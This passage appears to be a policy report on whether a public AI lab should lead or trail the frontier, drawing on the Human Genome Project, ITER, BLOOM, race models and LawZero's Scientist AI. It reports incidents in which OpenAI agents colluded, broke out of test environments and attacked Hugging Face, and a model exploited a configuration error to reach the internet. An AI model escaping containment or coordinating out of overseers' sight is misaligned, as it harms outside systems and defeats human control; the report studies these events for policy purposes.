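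Venter and Adams both worked at the NIH until the early 1990s, when they left to run a non-profit institute with a commercial partner. Adams also had an NIH grant to sequence human DNA for the HGP and had attended that year's Bermuda meeting. Like the group that left Ai2 for Microsoft, they were few but knew the work very well. Money was only part of the attraction, since Venter had long disagreed with the HGP's methods and thought its work was too fragmented. The leaders of the biggest public centres stayed.

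The announcement could have ended the HGP. Some critics called on Congress to stop funding it, and Venter suggested that the public project could sequence the mouse instead. At a congressional hearing in June 1998, Collins argued that only the public project was committed to closing every gap and releasing its data daily, and Congress kept funding it.

The Wellcome Trust then increased its funding, and in 1999 the HGP concentrated its sequencing in five centres, whose leaders often spoke weekly. The project adopted the same new sequencing machines as Celera, moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, and added a rough draft that would cover most of the genome by 2001. A faster rival therefore sped up the public project, although the draft had more gaps than the HGP had originally wanted to publish.

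On 26 June 2000, Collins and Venter joined President Clinton at the White House to announce a first survey of the genome. Patrinos had negotiated an agreement to call the race a tie, and the two sides published their drafts in February 2001. But Celera had been able to download the HGP's data throughout the race, and its draft relied on them, though the two sides still dispute how much. The HGP had no equivalent access to Celera's data, so the HGP's own Bermuda rules helped Celera more than they helped the HGP.

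The rules nevertheless outlasted the race. Funders and scientists extended them to other large biology projects at a 2003 meeting in Florida, in a looser form that called for rapid rather than daily release. Waterston thinks the rules would have had less impact without Celera as a contrast. Celera never adopted them or made the quarterly releases it had promised. The HGP kept its influence over scientists who depended on public funders, but it could not make a private company share its data.

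### What Celera's restrictions cost

The HGP could still end Celera's control of a gene by sequencing it again, after which anyone could use it. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams 2012, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2013) used this to measure the harm the restrictions had done. For up to two years from 2001, Celera held 1,682 genes that the HGP had not yet sequenced, about 6 per cent of all known human genes. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence.

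Celera's genes led to less later work. By 2009, they had an average of 1.2 publications linking them to a trait or disease, against 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 per cent of them featured in a diagnostic test, against 5.4 per cent of the others. But the HGP had sequenced many medically important genes early, so the genes left to Celera may have been less interesting. Williams therefore made three further, more careful comparisons.

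| Comparison | What it accounts for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Celera's genes with other genes | How much scientists had published on each gene before 2001 | Roughly 20–30 per cent less later research and product development |
| The same gene before and after the HGP sequenced it | Anything permanent about the gene | 45 per cent fewer publications a year under Celera, and a 22 per cent lower chance of a reported link to a trait |
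| Celera genes that the HGP reached in 2002 with those it reached in 2003 | Differences between Celera's genes and the rest | Genes held for the extra year had fewer reported links for years afterwards |

The before-and-after comparison uses the equation

*Y* = *a* + *b* + *βC* + error,

where *Y* is the number of publications on a gene in a given year, *a* is a constant for that gene and *b* is a constant for that year. *C* is 1 while only Celera has sequenced the gene and 0 afterwards. The gene constant removes lasting differences in medical promise, and the year constant removes changes that affect every gene, such as a rise in research funding. The estimate of *β* was about −0.11, or one publication lost for every nine gene-years under Celera's control.

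Comparing the genes the HGP reached in 2002 with those it reached in 2003 is useful because earlier publications did not predict which ones it would reach first. The gap between the two groups was statistically significant only in some years, but it is consistent with the other results. Williams concludes that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

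Celera may still have done more good than harm. Williams points out that its entry may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, which would have benefited everyone. The estimate measures the benefit of making a gene freely available once someone has sequenced it. The HGP provided that benefit for these genes even though it sequenced them after Celera.

The public project's slower pace still mattered to drug companies. They paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for access to its database, although they knew that the data would be public within about two years. They wanted a head start, which a free copy in 2003 could not give them.

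The comparison with AI is weakest here, because sequencing had a fixed end point. A gene that the HGP sequenced in 2003 was as useful as the same gene from Celera in 2001, and once the HGP had finished, Celera had no newer human genome to sell. If a public AI lab matched a 2026 model in 2028, the companies would already have newer models. The HGP could also speed up because its funders were richer than its rival, and no public AI lab is in that position. By the usual estimates, the HGP cost about $3 billion and Celera's genome about $300 million, although the public figure includes mapping and work on other species.

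### ITER and the fusion companies

Fusion reactors try to produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei. ITER, a fusion reactor involving about 35 countries, is a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, which uses magnets to confine plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. In July 2024 its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, postponed the first plasma from 2025 to at least 2033 and full magnetic energy from 2033 to 2036, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire*. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, which summarises a report in The Economist, gives 2039 for full operation and reports that the cost has risen from $18 billion to $32.4 billion.

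The way governments divided the work on ITER contributed to its delay. Members mostly supply parts instead of money, and each wanted its own industry to make important ones. Russia, the EU, the US, Japan, China and South Korea all make pieces of the magnets. A joint AI lab could make a similar mistake if every member insisted on hosting some of the lab's processors.

Private fusion companies have meanwhile raised $14.24 billion since 2021, almost a third of it in the latest twelve months, according to *Nuclear fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (Tracey, 2026). Techniques de l'Ingénieur counts 66 private projects in February 2026, 35 of them in the US. One of the best known, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, expects its first plasma by 2027, at least six years before ITER.

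All private fusion investment since 2021 totals less than half of ITER's estimated cost, so lack of money does not explain why ITER is slower. The companies can build smaller machines and change their designs without asking dozens of governments. But their lead is more in schedules than in results. In February 2026, Helion Energy became the first private company to demonstrate measurable fusion between deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that most reactor designs use. Public laboratories had done this in the 1990s.

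The clearest departures have been from the national laboratories that do much of the research behind ITER. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Commonwealth in 2018, and people from Germany's Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics helped found Proxima Fusion in 2023. These moves suggest that an international project may have to compete with companies for experts even when they have not hired its employees, because both recruit from the same laboratories. They do not show how many people have left ITER itself.

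ITER has probably missed some knowledge by fixing its design early. Its superconducting magnets are a type that was already well established when its members agreed on the design. Commonwealth uses a newer superconductor that works at higher temperatures and can produce stronger magnetic fields, which lets it build a much smaller tokamak. ITER's engineers can read about these magnets but will not gain experience operating them at ITER. A public AI lab that spent five years building a data centre around one kind of chip could have the same problem.

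ITER knows a great deal about building a very large machine, and since 2024 it has tried to share that knowledge. At a workshop that year, Barabaschi offered companies both its "know-how" and its "know-how-not", the lessons of years of mistakes, according to ITER's *Knowledge dissemination*. A permanent programme followed on 1 November (Coblentz, 2024, *Launch of the Private Sector Fusion Engagement project*). US ITER's *Private sector fusion engagement initiated by the ITER Organization* explains that companies from member countries can ask a help desk for documents, put questions to experts and request visits. ITER first checks each document for export controls and other people's intellectual property, and the company must sign a user agreement.

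Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights* reports that ITER has shared more than 10,000 documents and opened its modelling software to outside developers. We cannot tell from that count whether any company changed a design because of the documents. Science|Business found that some companies doubted they had much to learn, and that firms based wholly in the UK would not receive everything. ITER's membership rules limit how far its knowledge can spread. Similar rules would be a problem for a public AI lab that wanted to improve safety at companies outside its member states.

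ITER had little influence over norms to begin with, because national regulators write the safety rules for fusion and can do so without owning the leading reactor. In 2023, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines more lightly than ordinary nuclear power stations.

Being late has hurt ITER less than it would hurt an AI lab, because no company sells fusion electricity yet, so none can use the profits from an early lead to build the next machine. Banks (2026), in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*, reports that about 70 per cent of fusion firms expect private fusion to supply commercial electricity by the 2030s, but that is their own forecast. If they are wrong, ITER may still produce important results first. AI companies already have paying customers and use their models to develop better ones, so an eight-year delay would leave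 a public AI lab several generations behind companies with large revenues.

### BLOOM

BLOOM is the closest precedent in AI. More than 1,000 researchers built the model in a collaboration called BigScience, which the company Hugging Face coordinated. France's National Center for Scientific Research supported the project, and the team trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025, *If open source is to win, it must go public*). The computing grant was worth about €3 million.

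BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than the 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3, and covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training it took 384 processors about three and a half months, or roughly a million processor-hours. That is about 1 per cent of the yearly contribution that EFAI's member states are considering.

BLOOM's size made it look closer to the frontier than it was. Training it on 366 billion tokens took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, by a rough estimate of six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had used about 3.2 × 10²³ in 2020. Google's PaLM, which came out three months before BLOOM, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴, more than six times as much as BLOOM.

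BLOOM's performance fits these figures. In a Stanford University comparison, its accuracy on English tasks was similar to that of the original GPT-3. It was well behind the improved versions that OpenAI was selling by then, and behind OPT, an open model of almost the same size from Meta. BLOOM was therefore about two years behind in English. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BLOOM because its training was divided among many languages. But four months after BLOOM's release, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was far easier for the public to use.

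Few people left BLOOM in the ordinary sense, because most contributors already had other jobs and the collaboration was temporary, but some soon used their experience elsewhere. Teven Le Scao, Lucile Saulnier and Thomas Wang helped write the BLOOM paper and, in 2023, the 18-author paper on Mistral's first model. Daniel Hesslow and Julien Launay later worked on Falcon, a model from a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi. A project two years behind the frontier could therefore still train people to build better models. France gained from this because Mistral is French, but BigScience did not keep these people together to build a successor.

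The project also preserved some of the practical knowledge that companies keep secret. The team published its code and a running log of the training, including hardware failures and attempts that went wrong. Other developers could learn from these records even if they had no use for the model.

BLOOM had some influence on norms through its licence, which let anyone download the weights but prohibited certain harmful uses. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, adapted the licence for their own model in August 2022. This influence depended on a group willing to write the licence and a release that people noticed, not on having the best language model. It was also limited. Meta wrote its own terms for Llama, and Mistral released its first model under a standard software licence without such restrictions.

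BLOOM had much less effect on which models people used. Tan and colleagues argue that private companies trained all of the strongest and most popular open models. In May 2025, one of Meta's Llama models had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, while a version of Ai2's OLMo had 29,000. Downloads are a crude measure because software can fetch the same model repeatedly, but a roughly 200-fold difference still suggests that people used the Llama model far more.

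Cost was one obstacle for BLOOM's users. Its weights took up 352 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so running it without compression required at least five of the 80-gigabyte processors the team had trained it on. Tan and colleagues want public money to pay for running models and adapting them to users' needs, as well as for training them. If a public lab spent its whole budget on training, few people could end up being able to afford to run the model, even if it were free to download.

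BLOOM is a poor guide to what a permanent lab with a billion euros could achieve. It was a one-off project with a small grant, and its two-year lag was due more to its limited resources than to its being public. BLOOM could also publish everything because the model was too weak to pose much danger to outsiders. The HGP's data posed little danger either, and both projects gained much of their influence by giving their work away. A public AI lab near the frontier could not safely release a model that could help someone attack a hospital. It would also have to respond more carefully to a faster rival. The HGP sped up and published a draft with gaps, which put nobody in danger, but an AI lab that hurried in the same way might have less time to test its model before using it.

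## Is it safer to stay behind on purpose?

A public AI lab could avoid a race like the one with Celera by choosing to stay behind, for example by about a year. Its founders would give up any chance of owning the best model and hope to gain safety in return. Staying behind would probably make the lab's own work safer, but it is much harder to show that it would make the leading companies safer.

### What a lab would gain by waiting

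A company with a strong rival close behind has a reason to release its next model early. A lab that stays a year behind gives the company much less reason to hurry, because few customers would wait for the lab's version.

Such a lab would also build only what others had already built, so it would add no new dangerous ability. But publishing a model is riskier than building one. Suppose the lab matches GPT-6 Astra in September 2027, when Astra will be a year old, and publishes the weights. Until then, hackers may have had to get past OpenAI's filters to use a model that good. The release adds danger unless someone else has already published the weights of an equally capable model. A lab that wants to spread nothing new should therefore compare its model with the best one anyone can download, rather than with the frontier.

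Waiting also lets a lab learn from other people's accidents. AI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and a lab twelve months behind would not test models that strong until July 2027. By then it could have read the published investigations and isolated its test network properly. It could not learn from accidents that companies kept private.

The lag would save money too. Under Abecassis and colleagues' projections, a lab that settled for 2026's leading cluster and training run instead of 2027's would save $6.8 billion, more than seventy times AISI's annual budget. But safety research would benefit only if governments let the lab keep the money, and a finance minister might prefer to cut the lab's budget.

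The main objection to staying behind is that other labs would not have to do the same. If a leading company has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the public lab has none, the world still faces the 5 per cent. The public lab could reduce the main risk only by changing what the leaders do. It would also be studying the problems of older systems, which would seriously hamper its work on safeguards and forecasts.

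### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how rivals affect a leader's caution. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

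A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* is the teams' enmity, where 0 means they do not mind who wins and 1 means they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its gap over the second team, *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

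*s* − *Δ* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, or full safety if *Δ*/*e* is 1 or more.

Suppose two companies have capabilities of 1 and 0.8, and enmity is 0.5. The gap is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The table shows what happens when a public lab joins them.

| Public lab's capability | Leader's gap over its nearest rival | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
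|---|---|---|---|
| No public lab | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |

The lab at 0.5 leaves the chance of disaster at 60 per cent, because the leader is still worried about the other company. A lab at 0.9 makes the leader take more risk, even though the lab never wins.

The model gives every team the same enmity, but the reasoning also applies when teams differ. If the lab at 0.9 had an enmity of only 0.1, it would gain too little from winning to justify the extra risk. The leader could ignore it, and the chance of disaster would return to 60 per cent. A public lab could therefore come close to the leader without doing harm if the companies believed it did not mind losing. They would have little reason to believe this if its member governments had said they wanted a national advantage.

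Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk before anyone knows how capable each team will be. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

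Adding teams never lowers the risk when teams know nothing about anyone's capability or know everyone's. When each team knows only its own, extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The paper recommends encouraging teams to merge, which supports Brundage's plan to combine the existing frontier projects but not a plan to add another competitor. In the table, though, an extra team is dangerous because it may end up close to the leader. A lab that reliably stayed far behind would not add this risk.

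More surprisingly, risk is lowest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because a team that learns it has a close rival may cut its precautions. In this model, a public lab that published precise rankings of the companies could make them less careful. But the paper also warns that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. Rankings also help regulators, whom the model leaves out.

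The model omits other things that matter here. It assigns each team's capability by chance, so no team can choose to trail. Each team makes one decision and never reacts to an accident. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, whereas a real follower could lose control of an AI that was not the best in the world. The percentages illustrate the argument and are not estimates of the actual chance of a disaster.

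### What later models and an experiment add

A distant follower matters more if the outcome of the race is uncertain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and gives the one in front a probability of winning, if both pause, of

1 / (1 + exp(−*Δ*/*σ*)),

where *Δ* is its lead and *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology. With a lead of 0.5 and low uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1), it wins 99 per cent of the time. If *σ* is 0.5, it wins only 73 per cent of the time. A leader might therefore worry about a public lab that was far behind in language models but was betting on a new method, as EFAI and SPRIND's teams plan to do. Choosing a different approach may put more pressure on the leaders than copying them a year late.

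Staying behind on purpose also reassures the leaders less if the lab's capabilities are secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible to rivals only after a delay. A leader that sees only a public lab's released models cannot tell whether the lab is a year behind or has a better model it hasn't released. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by the economists Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. For its restraint to reassure the leaders, a public lab would probably have to let them, or an inspector they trusted, check its training runs.

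Fudenberg and Koh also found that the firms can go on racing forever when the risk is low but not when it is high. The leaders' fear of a disaster may therefore slow them more than anything a follower does. Another result in the same review, from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, is that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This is a reason not to create another competitor, although a lab that was not trying to win might not have the same effect.

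Some models of the AI race are of little use for studying a public lab. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, assumes two equal players, though it acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states.

Some experimental evidence suggests that being behind makes people less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose "Safe" and moved one step or "Unsafe" and moved one and a half. Unsafe moves earned players more immediately but raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. This chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

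The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence that position mattered is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. Position had a different effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

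Fernández Domingos and Han set out to test whether the level of risk and players' attitudes to risk affected their choices, and found no significant effect of either. They looked at position only afterwards, so other researchers need to repeat that result before anyone relies on it. An important difference from AI development is that a reckless player in the game endangered only their own winnings.

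The experiment still suggests a problem for founders who hope that a follower will be careful, because a lab that falls behind against its will may take risks to catch up. A lab might not feel that it was losing if it had chosen to trail, but the experiment didn't test this, since no player in the game had chosen to be behind.

### Why Anthropic wanted to work at the frontier

Anthropic gave the best-known argument against staying behind in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company thought that safety research needed an organisation that could work with large models and put safety first. It gave several reasons:

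- The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Another is debate, in which models argue against each other to help a human judge.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to prove it.

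A footnote added that buying access to another company's model was not enough for research on its internals or on how to train it.

Not all of these reasons require a lab to have the newest model. Constitutional AI needs a large enough model, and anyone can now download models far stronger than those Anthropic had in 2023. Comparing models of different sizes also works behind the frontier, as AISI and its partners showed with poisoned training data. The first and last reasons are harder to answer, because a danger that begins at a certain level of ability will appear first in the strongest models. But a tester with deep enough access to those models could study it too. Few companies offered such access in 2023, so the footnote was more persuasive then than it is now.

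Anthropic acknowledged that safety research on large models could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution could leave careful researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier". The company said it generally did not publish research that made models more capable, because it did not want to accelerate progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude more widely once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

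That delay is an example of voluntary restraint by a company with a strong model. It did not stop the race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic may have kept some pressure off its rivals for a few months, but no one can know how much faster they would have moved if Claude had come out first.

Critics have since accused Anthropic of abandoning its restraint. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online forum discussion of the essay, one commenter wrote that an employee had reportedly said the company wanted to stay near the front so that its research would be relevant, but not at the very front, where it would speed up the race. The commenter found this strategy plausible but doubted that Claude's release fitted it, since Claude seemed better than the models already available to the public.

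*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors, staff and others the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, and according to the post it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

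The 2023 essay does not contain such a promise. It explains why Anthropic held back one model and kept some research private, and it argues against falling far behind. The critics' case therefore depends mainly on private conversations that outsiders cannot check. But Anthropic did not stay behind the leaders. In April 2026 its Mythos Preview was among the first models to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

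Anthropic sells frontier models, so it also had a commercial interest in concluding that safety research required them. A public lab would not need the revenue, so it might find it easier to stay behind the frontier. But its researchers could be just as convinced by the scientific argument, and ask for a larger model each year.

### LawZero's different kind of AI

LawZero is trying to avoid the choice between leading and following by building a different kind of system. Yoshua Bengio founded the Montreal non-profit in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would give it up to C$300 million to pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. It resembles a public international AI lab because two governments are its largest announced funders, but they do not own it. According to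 BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure.

The leading companies build agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. LawZero wants to build "Scientist AI", which would have no goals of its own and would estimate how likely statements are to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design.

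Before training, software would separate facts from claims. If someone writes on a website that a drug is safe, the training data would record that they wrote it, not that the drug is safe. The predictor should then learn to explain why people say things instead of imitating them. Training would also reward the predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone uses its answers. Chatbots learn partly from people's approval, which can teach them to flatter or mislead, and LawZero hopes to remove that incentive.

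A separate program, the guardrail, would decide whether to release an answer. It would ask the predictor for the chance of harm with and without the release, and withhold the answer if

ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] ≥ *α*.

Here *p*₁ is the chance of harm if the system gives the answer, *p*₀ is the chance if it does not, and the designers choose *α*. Suppose *α* is 1. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent scores about 1.6, so the guardrail blocks it. One that raises it from 1 to 1.2 per cent scores about 0.2, so the guardrail allows it.

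The paper's main theorem is that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data about equally well before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Those numbers are only illustrative, since Bengio and colleagues measure neither quantity. They argue that *R* should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* should be small because nothing in the training rewards harm. The theorem follows easily from a limit on *C*, so the argument depends on whether real training would keep *C* within that limit.

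LawZero's results so far are mostly theoretical. The paper lists requirements for the software that separates facts from claims but does not give a finished method. In one LawZero study, open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. This is useful safety research that a lab can do far behind the frontier, but it does not test Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic article from November 2026, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

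LawZero's first product is supposed to watch other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, and block harmful actions. A lag could be a problem for this work because the safety argument covers a predictor that develops hidden goals, but not mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A predictor too weak to understand a new hacking technique could make such a mistake and let the attack through. Recognising an attack may take less ability than inventing one, so the predictor could be weaker than the model it watches, but LawZero has yet to show how much weaker.

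*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agents and that the method would fall short in both theory and practice. LawZero claims less than its critics sometimes suggest. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built around the predictor. But LawZero is researching such agents, so its systems could become more like those of the leading companies.

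### Could a lab keep its lag steady?

A lab that stays one year behind still has to train a stronger model every year. If it repeated the previous year's leading training run at a third of the original price, it would spend, by the same projections, about $0.4 billion in 2027, $0.9 billion in 2028 and $2.2 billion in 2029, a sixfold rise in two years.

The lab's models would also become more dangerous. If task lengths keep doubling every four months, each year's model could handle tasks eight times as long as the previous year's. The lag would give the lab a year to prepare for each new danger, but it would still have to handle the danger itself. Its members might decide that a certain level of ability was too risky to build, even a year after the companies. The lab would then have to stop, and its lag would grow for as long as the companies continued.

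If the leading developers paused for a long time, the lab would also have to pause to stay the same distance behind, just when its members saw a chance to catch up.

Some members would probably want to take that chance. Abecassis and colleagues, who include Bengio, hope that a joint lab will reach the frontier and then follow or even surpass it, and they expect it to strengthen its members' armed forces. Governments that joined for these reasons would not be satisfied with a permanent lag. LawZero has a more modest aim, but the Canadian and German ministers who announced its funding also spoke of sovereignty, and Canada's industry minister mentioned jobs. None of them asked LawZero to match OpenAI, but they could still face awkward questions if hospitals in Montreal and Berlin kept buying American models.

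Researchers may have their own reasons to move closer to the frontier. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI partly as a way to help people build even smarter AI systems more safely. Staff who believed their method was the safest could reasonably argue that their lab should have the most powerful system.

The founders could make a chosen lag harder to abandon by writing it into the lab's treaty. The treaty might forbid the lab to train any model that scores higher than the best open-weight model on an agreed set of tests, unless every member votes to lift the limit. Before each large training run, an outside inspector could check compliance by estimating the model's likely score from the planned compute, although new training methods would make the estimate less reliable. This rule would suit a lab that studies safety, but a government that wanted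 the lab to end its country's dependence on American models would have good reason to refuse to sign the treaty.

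## Does the risk simply stay with private developers?

A treaty could keep a public lab a safe distance behind the frontier, but it would not make OpenAI or Google DeepMind any more careful. Critics of a trailing lab therefore object that careless developers would continue to operate alongside it.

Suppose three private developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any given year. The chance that at least one causes a disaster that year is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. The table uses these invented numbers to show what difference a public lab could make.

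| Situation | Yearly chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| Three private developers at 1% each | 2.97% |
| The same three, plus a perfectly safe public lab | 2.97% |
| The same three, plus a public lab with a 0.2% risk of its own | 3.16% |
| A perfectly safe public lab whose methods halve the risk at two developers | 1.99% |
| A perfectly safe public lab whose methods halve the risk at all three | 1.49% |

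The objection that the risk simply stays with private developers is correct if nobody learns from the lab. The lab's value for safety depends on what other developers adopt. If adoption cut the yearly risk from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, the risk over ten years would fall from 26 per cent to 18 per cent.

When the chances are this small, the total is roughly the sum of the separate risks. If the lab's work removes a share *h* of the risk *p* at each developer, and the lab adds a risk *q* of its own, it makes the world safer as long as

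*p*₁*h*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ > *q*.

If two developers each halve a 1 per cent risk, their risks fall by a total of 1 percentage point. A lab that adds a smaller risk of its own could therefore still be worth having.

The reduction in risk also depends on which developers adopt the lab's methods. Suppose two careful companies have risks of 0.5 per cent each and a careless one has 2 per cent, which again makes about 3 per cent in total. Halving the risk at both careful companies would lower the total to about 2.5 per cent, while halving it at only the careless one would lower it to about 2 per cent. Careful companies are probably the most willing to take a public lab's advice, so voluntary adoption may reduce risk least where it is highest.

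### How free were the companies in 2026?

Private developers faced some constraints by late 2026, so it was too strong to call them unconstrained, as people who make this objection often do. But most of the constraints were ones the companies had chosen or could easily live with.

The main test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and work together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

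OpenAI stopped work on its models after the July attack and again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches 'extensive' review after multiple rogue agent incidents* reports that OpenAI promised to restart only with additional safeguards and expected it might have to pause again. OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

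A week's pause does little by itself to reduce risk. If a developer's 1 per cent annual risk is spread evenly over the year, the pause lowers it to about 0.98 per cent. The repairs the developer makes during the pause matter much more. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough, and its pause did not oblige any other company to stop.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its 2023 pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts this behaviour, because a leader with a close rival can take fewer precautions without losing its lead.

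California's SB 53 did not prevent the change, because it lets developers rewrite their own frameworks. Its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than a thousandth of the projected cost of 2026's leading training run. The law may still influence companies, because investigators and plaintiffs can cite a published promise that a company has broken. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

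The federal government has mostly relied on promises. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
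- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and it does not name the auditors or specify what they must test.

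The newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* argues that all the signatories already had these controls, that the accord commits them to less than they had publicly demanded that month, and that it sets no deadlines. The White House has since partly addressed the lack of deadlines. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, it announced after a later meeting with the signatories that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will still choose their own auditors, and there is no penalty for missing a date.

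Existing law may be a stronger constraint. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that the Federal Trade Commission can compel executives to testify in its investigation of AI companies, and that a new federal task force is considering how liability law could hold the companies responsible for wrongdoing. Both mostly work after an accident. Fear of a lawsuit can make a company more careful beforehand, but none of these American measures lets an official stop a dangerous training run before it starts. The critics are therefore largely right that private developers will carry on, though a trailing lab could still make them safer.

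### Methods that companies would adopt

A company will voluntarily adopt a safety method if it expects the method to save more than it costs. Suppose a disaster would cost the company €20 billion and the rest of the world €1 trillion. A method that lowers the yearly chance of disaster from 1 to 0.5 per cent is worth €100 million a year to the company and about €5 billion a year to everyone else. If the method costs €500 million a year, the company will probably refuse it, even though the total benefit would be about ten times the cost.

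A public lab could help by doing the engineering needed to bring the cost below €100 million. It could do much of this work without the best model, but it would need a company willing to try the method on a current one. It should also measure how much the method reduces a model's speed and usefulness, since companies will ask about these first. If the cost cannot fall far enough, the method will not spread unless governments require it or pay for it.

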